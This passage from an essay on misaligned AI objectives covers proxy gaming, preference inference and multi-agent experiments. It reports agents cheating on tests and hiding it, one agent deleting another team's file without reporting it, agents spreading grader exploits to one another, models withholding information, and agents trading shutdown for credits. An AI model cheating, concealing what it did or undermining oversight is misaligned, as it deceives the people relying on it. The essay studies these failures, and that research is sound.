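| 10 | 90 | 6.80 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.80 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The AI's optimum is to spend nothing on parks. As b approaches zero, ln b falls without limit, and so does the true value.

If the town starts by spending 10 on clinics, the AI's first changes make residents better off, so anyone who judged the objective by its early results would trust it. A weak AI that never raised that spending past 60 would do almost no harm, because the damage comes from maximising the objective well.

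In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with limited resources, where people care about several attributes and always prefer more of each. The AI's objective includes only some of these attributes. The paper proves that maximising this objective eventually pushes people's utility below any given level, however low, if two conditions hold. First, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Second, for every level of utility, the feasible states that are at least that good must form a closed and bounded set, which roughly means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it impossible or undesirable.

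The town meets both conditions if we measure the attributes as ln a and ln b. It would not meet the second if the true value were a + b. Clinics could then replace parks one for one, so spending everything on clinics would do no harm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue plus engagement reaches about 7.1 of each and leaves nothing for the other two, for a total of 14.1. Whichever two attributes the objective included, people ended up worse off than at the start.

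One remedy is to stop the AI from changing anything its objective omits. If the town spends 10 on clinics and 80 on parks and has 10 left over, an AI that can't touch the parks budget will spend that 10 on clinics, which is an improvement. But the designer has to protect even things they didn't think of.

People can also keep changing the objective. They name the attributes that matter most at the moment, let the AI work briefly and then choose again. In the town, the objective would mention clinics only until spending on them reached 50. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this makes steady progress if the AI works slowly enough for people to keep up and never wastes resources. If it could waste resources, the AI might ruin a park to gain a penny for clinics, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately.

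The AI must also let people change its objective, which brings back the off-switch problem. With many agents, all of them must accept each change, since an agent that kept the old objective would conflict with the rest.

### Proxies that cannot be gamed

Some incomplete objectives are harmless. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true value. Let J₁(π) be the expected value of policy π according to the proxy, and J₂(π) its expected true value. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

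J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable, because cleaning one more counted room always makes up for neglecting the kitchen. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which would be worth twice as much to the owner.

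Even the safer proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic with probability 10%, and otherwise doing nothing, scores 0.1 by the proxy. Cleaning the kitchen every time scores 0, although it is worth ten times as much to the owner. Skalse and colleagues prove that when an agent can choose any policy, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true function does, unless one of the two functions ranks all policies equally. The same is true even among only the policies that score nearly as high as possible by the proxy. But if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies that don't all lead to the same behaviour, there is always an unhackable proxy that neither ranks them all equally nor is equivalent to the true function.

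This definition is stricter than safety requires, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A robot that maximised the safer proxy would clean the attic and the bedroom, and the owner would get 2 out of a possible 3. Undervaluing some good behaviour does no harm if the robot was never going to try it. Their example is a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process.

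*Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore uses a looser test, which counts a policy as reward hacking only if it was optimised for a reasonable proxy and gives people less true value than some base policy, such as what people do now. If the town now spends 10 on clinics, the AI is reward hacking under this test only if it spends more than 90 on them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, feedback can correct a proxy until its best policy is no worse than the base policy. This guarantee is useful, but it doesn't promise any improvement over the base policy.

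A proxy that leaves nothing out can also fail badly. Russell's reassurance about a function that is only 0.1% wrong doesn't apply if a small error in the reward for each step adds up over time. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the objective slightly rewards a means to the real goal. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 100, but the agent then needs a thousand steps to reach it again. The objective also mistakenly gives 5 for each step the agent spends at the stage just before the goal. An agent that stays there scores 5 per step, while one that keeps reaching the goal averages about 0.1, so an agent that maximises this objective never reaches the goal.

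### Inferring goals from behaviour

A designer might avoid leaving out the parks by having the machine infer people's goals from their behaviour, as in an assistance game. But behaviour also depends on people's mistakes. Someone who loses a game of chess may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can never settle such questions. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which is whatever turns the person's goals into actions. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that connects them. In particular, each of these explanations fits everything a person does:

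- The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do.
- The person wants nothing and would act this way whatever their goals were.
- The person wants the opposite of what they do and always chooses what they like least.

More observation won't help, because these explanations would still fit even if the machine knew what the person would do in every possible situation. A machine that assumed people are perfectly rational would conclude that a gambler who keeps losing money wants to lose it.

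When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. All three explanations above are about as short as any explanation can be, because they add very little to a description of the behaviour. If we reverse both the person's goals and the way they pursue them in the correct explanation, the result fits equally well and is almost exactly as short.

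The correct explanation is probably longer than the three bad ones, since it has to describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that the correct explanation is longer, and they present this as a conjecture.

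They see "no reason for despair", because a few modest assumptions about people might be enough for a machine to learn the rest from data. People must already share some assumptions of this kind, since they constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes and often agree. A revised version of the paper mentions a promising attempt from 2019, which starts by assuming that a person usually chooses the better option and otherwise errs at random, then adjusts this model to fit someone whose errors follow a pattern.

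Reinforcement learning from human feedback also assumes that people usually choose the better of two answers, and the usefulness of current chatbots suggests that this is often good enough. But people tend to like answers that agree with them, so models trained on their choices learn to flatter. The theorem doesn't rule out machines learning most of what people want, but if the assumptions are wrong, more data of the same kind won't reveal the error, just as more evidence won't correct a machine whose prior rules out the right goal. Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem, because a machine still has to make assumptions about how honest and self-aware they are.

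### How often current models game their tasks

Current AI agents don't maximise an explicit utility function, but they work on tasks with checks, such as tests a program must pass. These checks are proxies for what the user wants. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes reward hacking as passing a task's checks in a way that defeats its purpose, and warns that neither people nor AI judges detect it reliably.

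In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests. One test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

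| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google DeepMind) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The agent freed the space as instructed, but at the expense of something the user presumably also cared about.

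The differences between models suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce gaming. But even a rate of 0.8% would mean about eight cases in a thousand tasks. The score doesn't measure how much harm the cheating would do, or whether a model cheats because it has the wrong goal or because it misjudges what the user would allow.

Other tests have found much more cheating, sometimes by models from the same companies. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by the evaluation organisation METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one coding test. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a British government test cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. The AI Security Institute, which ran that test, treats its cheating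 rates as lower bounds because the AI monitor it used may have missed some cases.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or inferring the answer from nearby data. The lowest reward hacking rate among the models was 0%. Because results depend heavily on the tasks, a low score on one test is limited evidence about how a model will behave on others.

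### When every agent has the same wrong objective

If all of a town's AIs had the sole objective of maximising spending on clinics, none would object when another cut the parks budget to zero. They would have a reason to hide the cut, because people who noticed it might change the objective. Adding more AIs to review the budget wouldn't help if they had the same objective. They would still catch arithmetic mistakes, since these might reduce spending on clinics, but they would approve the cut to parks.

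Sharing an objective also changes how errors are distributed among agents. Suppose there are three agents, and each objective a designer writes has a 10% chance of being harmful. If the agents have separate objectives and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are sound is about 73%, and the chance that all three are harmful is 0.1%. If they share one objective, these chances are 90% and 10%. Sharing is therefore safer if one harmful agent could cause a disaster alone, and more dangerous if sound agents could have stopped a harmful one. In practice, errors in separately written objectives won't be fully independent, as with the near-identical AIs discussed earlier.

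Agents that work on the same task sometimes report one another. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 100 Gemini agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. They solved 37 honestly before one agent found a way to fool the automatic grader. The trick spread through the agents' shared library, and within 27 minutes they had used it to get false proofs of the other 34 accepted. According to the technology site tbreak, about 24% of the agents resisted by checking the false proofs, warning others, filing complaints or refusing to take part. They couldn't stop the cheating because they had no way to enforce the rules.

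This is evidence against the claim that agents with a common task never have a motive to report. But it doesn't refute the argument about a shared utility function, because the agents evidently cared about something besides the grader's score. An agent that cared only about the score would have had no reason to object, but these agents' training had also given them some regard for honesty or for their instructions.

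Such resistance is not reliable. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses an incident in which OpenAI agents used a message board to share ways to cheat. It finds no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop this, perhaps because only agents already looking for ways to cheat were likely to find the board.

Agents can also pick up errors from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code would fail, and told them not to cheat to pass it. Agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone, and 94% of the time when they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result. How a model behaves alone can therefore be a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave.

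Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, never cheated in the same experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A team that included different models might therefore catch errors that a team of copies would spread. Warnings also reduced cheating. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning and 2 after two. A warning was much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat, and 82% of agents still cheated.

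Agents with different objectives have a stronger motive to check one another, and they can sometimes correct each other's errors even if none has the right goal. Suppose one AI in the town wants only clinics and another wants only parks. If they bargain as equals and neither gets anything without an agreement, Nash's rule gives each 50, which is also the best result for residents.

Suppose they fight instead, and the conflict destroys half the budget, leaving 25 each for clinics and parks. The true value is then 6.44, compared with 7.82 under a correct shared objective and roughly zero under one that leaves only 0.01 for parks. If the shared objective either is correct or omits parks, conflict is better when the chance of omission is above about 18%. But if the likely error is only a slightly wrong weight, sharing is clearly better. An AI that maximised ln a + 0.9 ln b would spend about 53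 on clinics and 47 on parks, and residents would hardly notice the difference.

A real conflict between powerful AIs could destroy far more than half of what people value. Rival AIs also protect only what at least one of them wants. If residents valued libraries too and neither AI did, the two AIs would readily agree to close the libraries.

Designers can get some of the benefit of disagreement at less risk by giving a reviewer a different objective from the agents that do the work. A reviewer can keep bad work from being used without changing what the workers try to do. When Vaid added an AI reviewer that read the code, the reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But 59 of 172 workers still cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, even though the reviewer had rejected nearly all of the cheats they saw.

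## Experiments with language-model agents given a common goal

Developers can try to give language-model agents a common goal by writing it in each agent's prompt, training the agents together on one shared reward, or running every agent on the same weights in the hope that identical networks will pursue the same goals. None of these methods guarantees a common utility function. A model may follow its prompt badly, and copies with the same weights can have opposing instructions, like the buyer's and seller's agents in Project Deal. Most experiments so far test goals written in prompts, so they are better evidence about how well current models follow instructions than about how agents with a common utility function would behave.

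### A task in which helping costs nothing

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) designed a game in which agents lose nothing by cooperating. Ten agents, all running the same model, start with 100 pieces of information divided among them and play for 20 rounds. Each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four pieces. On its turn, an agent can ask others for the pieces it lacks, send pieces to others and submit finished tasks. A public directory lists which agents hold which pieces. Sending carries no penalty, and the sender keeps its own copy.

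Every agent is told in its prompt to maximise the group's total revenue and to cooperate. A finished task adds $10,000 to the revenue of the agent that submits it, so sending a piece doesn't change the sender's own revenue. Under the best policy, each agent asks for every piece it lacks, sends every piece others ask for, and submits each task as soon as it can. A program that follows this policy finishes about 204 tasks.

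Yadav and colleagues ran eight models five times each, and none came close to 204. To find out why, they automated one half of the exchange at a time. First, the software requested every missing piece on the agents' behalf, so a low score pointed to a failure to send pieces. Separately, the software answered every request truthfully, so a low score pointed to a failure to ask for pieces or submit tasks. The table gives each result as a percentage of the program's score.

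| Model | Normal game | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but was bad at asking and submitting. Three OpenAI models, o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini, did very well when the software replied for them but badly when they had to reply themselves. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these three withheld information. For o3, the agents' private notes support this, since about 39% of them contained explicit plans to withhold or bargain, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining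 chip", although the game has no market.

The conclusion is less secure for o3-mini. In the normal game, it sent about 95 pieces for every 100 requests, and automating the requests cut its output by two-thirds. An unwillingness to share doesn't explain why it did worse when the others asked for more. The automatic requests may have confused it or changed how it interpreted the game.

Yadav and colleagues then tried three remedies. A $1,000 bonus for each piece sent nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100. This suggests that o3 had not been maximising the group's revenue, since an agent doing so should hardly have needed the bonus. Each task needs four pieces, so a missing piece was already worth at least $2,500 to the group on average. Spelling out the best policy in the prompt doubled GPT-5-mini's output and raised o3's by 83%. The third remedy hid the other agents' revenues, the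 public system messages and each agent's own earlier notes. It more than doubled GPT-4.1-mini's very low output but reduced Claude Sonnet 4's by 15%.

These results show that telling agents to pursue a common goal may not give them one. They don't refute the claim that agents with the same utility function have no conflict of interest.

The game is artificial, and much stronger models have since replaced all eight models tested. More capable models were not reliably more cooperative (the correlation was 0.16), but eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) covers 25 models from seven providers, but the models had no common goal. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's models cooperated 69% to 72% of the time and Google's 8% to 57%. The wide range among Google's models suggests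 that cooperation depends heavily on the details of training.

### Programmers who cannot see each other's work

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents 652 programming tasks in which each agent had to add a different feature to the same software. The agents could exchange messages at any time, but each worked on its own copy of the code and couldn't see the other's changes. The experimenters then merged the two versions and tested both features.

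When pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to build two features together, they succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent building both. In a smaller test, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four.

Messages helped the agents avoid editing the same lines, but didn't significantly raise their success rate. In one case, two agents agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed the values their code should use, and the result failed. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts to find the main cause of each. In 42%, one agent had clearly said what it was doing and the other carried on as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and in 26% the agents failed to share information or answer questions. Pairs that began with a plan had conflicting edits 29% of the time, compared with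 52% for the rest.

Each agent had its own feature to deliver, so their goals were not quite identical, but the features were compatible and neither agent had anything to gain from spoiling the other's work. Most of these failures therefore look like miscoordination. Khatua and colleagues suggest that training may be a partial cause, because it teaches models to doubt claims they can't check. That doubt protects a model from users who try to mislead it, but a teammate with the same goal has no reason to lie.

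Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, found that teams of language-model agents often did little better than single agents on popular benchmarks. Their collection of more than 1,600 annotated records from seven systems includes 14 kinds of failure, which they group into faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. A common goal could help with misalignment between agents, but it would not fix bad design or poor checking.

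### One agent or a team at equal cost

Even a team that works well may be no better than one agent with the same resources. Five agents that discuss a question use several times as much computation as one agent that answers it once, and a single agent also improves when it gets several attempts.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies that compared teams of agents with a single model. In 123 comparisons, a team had beaten a single attempt by one model, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the single model could make several attempts. In a study by Choi and colleagues, for example, single answers were right 67.0% of the time on average, a debate among five agents reached 71.5%, and a majority vote among five separate answers reached 74.7%.

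Discussion can lower accuracy because agents with right answers may give them up. Suppose each round corrects 30% of the wrong answers and spoils 20% of the right ones. If 70% of the agents start out right, 65% will be right after one round, since 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65. At these rates, discussion helps only if fewer than 60% of the agents are right at the start.

Agents that all see the same material have no new facts to give one another. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tested agents that each held different evidence, which should give a team more to gain, and those that debated did worse than random guessing. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) likewise reports that, with equal thinking budgets, one agent matched or beat a team on questions that require several steps of reasoning.

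Teams do better when the work divides naturally. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared one agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, keeping the tools and computing budget the same. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored 63%, compared with 35% for one agent. On planning tasks in Minecraft, one agent scored 57%, while agents that worked separately and pooled their results scored 17%. One agent could make an item in three steps: look up the recipe, place the materials and craft the item. A team might assign one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although both answers were immediately available to every agent.

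By a measure based on the agents' logs, errors grew 17-fold when agents worked separately and about fourfold when a coordinator checked their work. But the overall error rates in the teams' final results were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's.

### Training on a shared reward

Training agents on a single team reward should come closer to a common utility function than a prompt does, but it can teach individual agents the wrong behavior. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) explains that an agent that contributes little or even does harm gets the same signal as its teammates. If a team succeeds while one member does nothing, training reinforces doing nothing. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) calls the resulting "lazy agents" a persistent problem. These agents are not free-riding in the usual sense, because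 they gain nothing by leaving the work to others. One remedy is to estimate how the result would have changed without an agent's contribution and reward that agent accordingly.

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) show in *Avalon-M1* that a plain shared reward can nevertheless work. They trained a model to run small organisations in which a chief executive hires up to eight specialists. All the agents use the same weights and communicate through a message board. Training makes everything the agents wrote more or less likely depending on how well the whole organisation did. A time limit rewards agents for working in parallel.

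After training, an organisation with eight specialists scored 39.0% on a test of very hard mathematical proofs, compared with 23.8% for a single copy of the model. It beat the single copy on 12 of 16 benchmarks, by a mean of 3.6 points. Two other models, placed in the same kind of organisation without this training, scored lower on 12 of the 16 than they did alone. The agents therefore seem to have learned skills from the shared reward that they could not have got from an organisational chart and a prompt. For example, the share of attempts in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67% during training.

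Much of the gain came from extra computation. A single copy that could write as much as the whole organisation achieved about four-fifths of the improvement, but took about three times as long.

The training may also have made the agents less likely to report harm. In safety tests, they almost always refused to take part in harmful acts, but as training went on, they became less likely to tell people about an attempted takeover or a cyberattack. In a third scenario, about whistleblowing, reporting fell and then recovered. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because the training never rewarded it, but they haven't tested this. If they are right, the shared reward left out something people care about, just as the town's AI left out parks.

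### Telling a model that it faces itself

Some experiments test whether models treat copies of themselves differently from other partners. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had models play a two-player game. Each player receives 10 points per round and decides how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenters multiply by 1.6 and split equally. As in the earlier example of pooled dollars, a selfish player should contribute nothing in a single round, while a player who wants the highest total should always contribute all 10, whoever the partner is.

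When both players were instructed to put collective welfare first, GPT-4o contributed 2.3 fewer points per round if it was told that its partner was also GPT-4o. When both were instructed to be selfish, the same information led it to contribute 3.0 more points per round. An agent that had adopted the collective goal would not have changed its contribution because of its partner's name.

Both effects nearly vanished when Long and Teplica reworded the instructions, stopped reminding the models whom they were playing, and stopped asking them to explain their choices. The supposed copies in these games were different models. In a third study, with four real copies in each game, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more when told to favour the collective and that the others were copies. But several other differences were not statistically significant.

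Newer models also respond to how the experimenter describes a copy. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, placed models in a simulation where each had to earn credits to keep running. GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted its own shutdown if this gave 10,000 extra credits to its "continuation", a copy with the same memory. When the researchers changed only the word, calling the copy a "fork", the model almost never accepted.

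Claude Fable 5.1 generally valued other models' credits as much as its own, whether or not those models were its copies, but it was more willing to let a model shut down if that model was said to spend its spare credits on video games. When Perrault and Wilder told the models that the simulation was an evaluation to be run many times, Fable began to favour its copies, while GPT-5.6 Sol became more selfish. Perrault and Wilder warn that such behaviour depends heavily on context and may not predict what models do elsewhere.

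Kundu and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in the prisoner's dilemma. Some models cooperated less when the experimenters described the same comparison as a measure of difference rather than similarity. Three models sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Identical weights may make agents easier to coordinate, but these experiments give little reason to think that current models regard a copy's interests as their own.

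### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The most impressive example of cooperation between AI agents so far is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether these equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that they do if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

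OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company divided agents running an unreleased model into groups whose members could message one another. Some groups tried to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth, others tried to prove that it can break down, and still others worked on different problems. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution. The staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect each group's best ideas and pass them on.

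The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents and finished about 88 hours after the effort began. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The agents working on this problem sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words). That is roughly 48,000 tokens per message, so the agents probably spent far more effort on reasoning than on talking to each other.

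A common goal may have helped because no agent had a reason to hide a useful idea from its group. But people chose that goal and divided it. The groups had different and sometimes opposing assignments, which kept them from all following the same mistaken approach. Quanta Magazine describes the agents as autonomous but working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The run is therefore weak evidence that thousands of agents with a common goal would organise themselves as well without people redirecting them.

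The problem also suited a large team because only one group had to succeed. If 100 groups each have an independent 3% chance of finding a proof, there is a 95% chance that at least one will. In a software project with 100 parts that must all work, even a 97% chance of success for each part gives only a 5% chance that the whole project works. The pairs of programmers in *CooperBench* had this second kind of problem. So does anyone writing a long proof, which needs careful checking because one wrong step can ruin the argument.

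Lean let people trust the result without reading everything the agents had written. The full Lean check came after the agents had found the proof, so it can't be how they found it. A flawed automatic check can also mislead a team, as when Gemini agents spread a trick for getting false proofs accepted.

OpenAI reports no comparison with a single agent or with separate agents that couldn't communicate, so it is unknown how much of the success came from cooperation and how much from computing power. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which implies about $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes. The clearest advantage of using so many agents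 was speed. At 100 tokens per second, one agent would need about 41 years to write 130 billion tokens.
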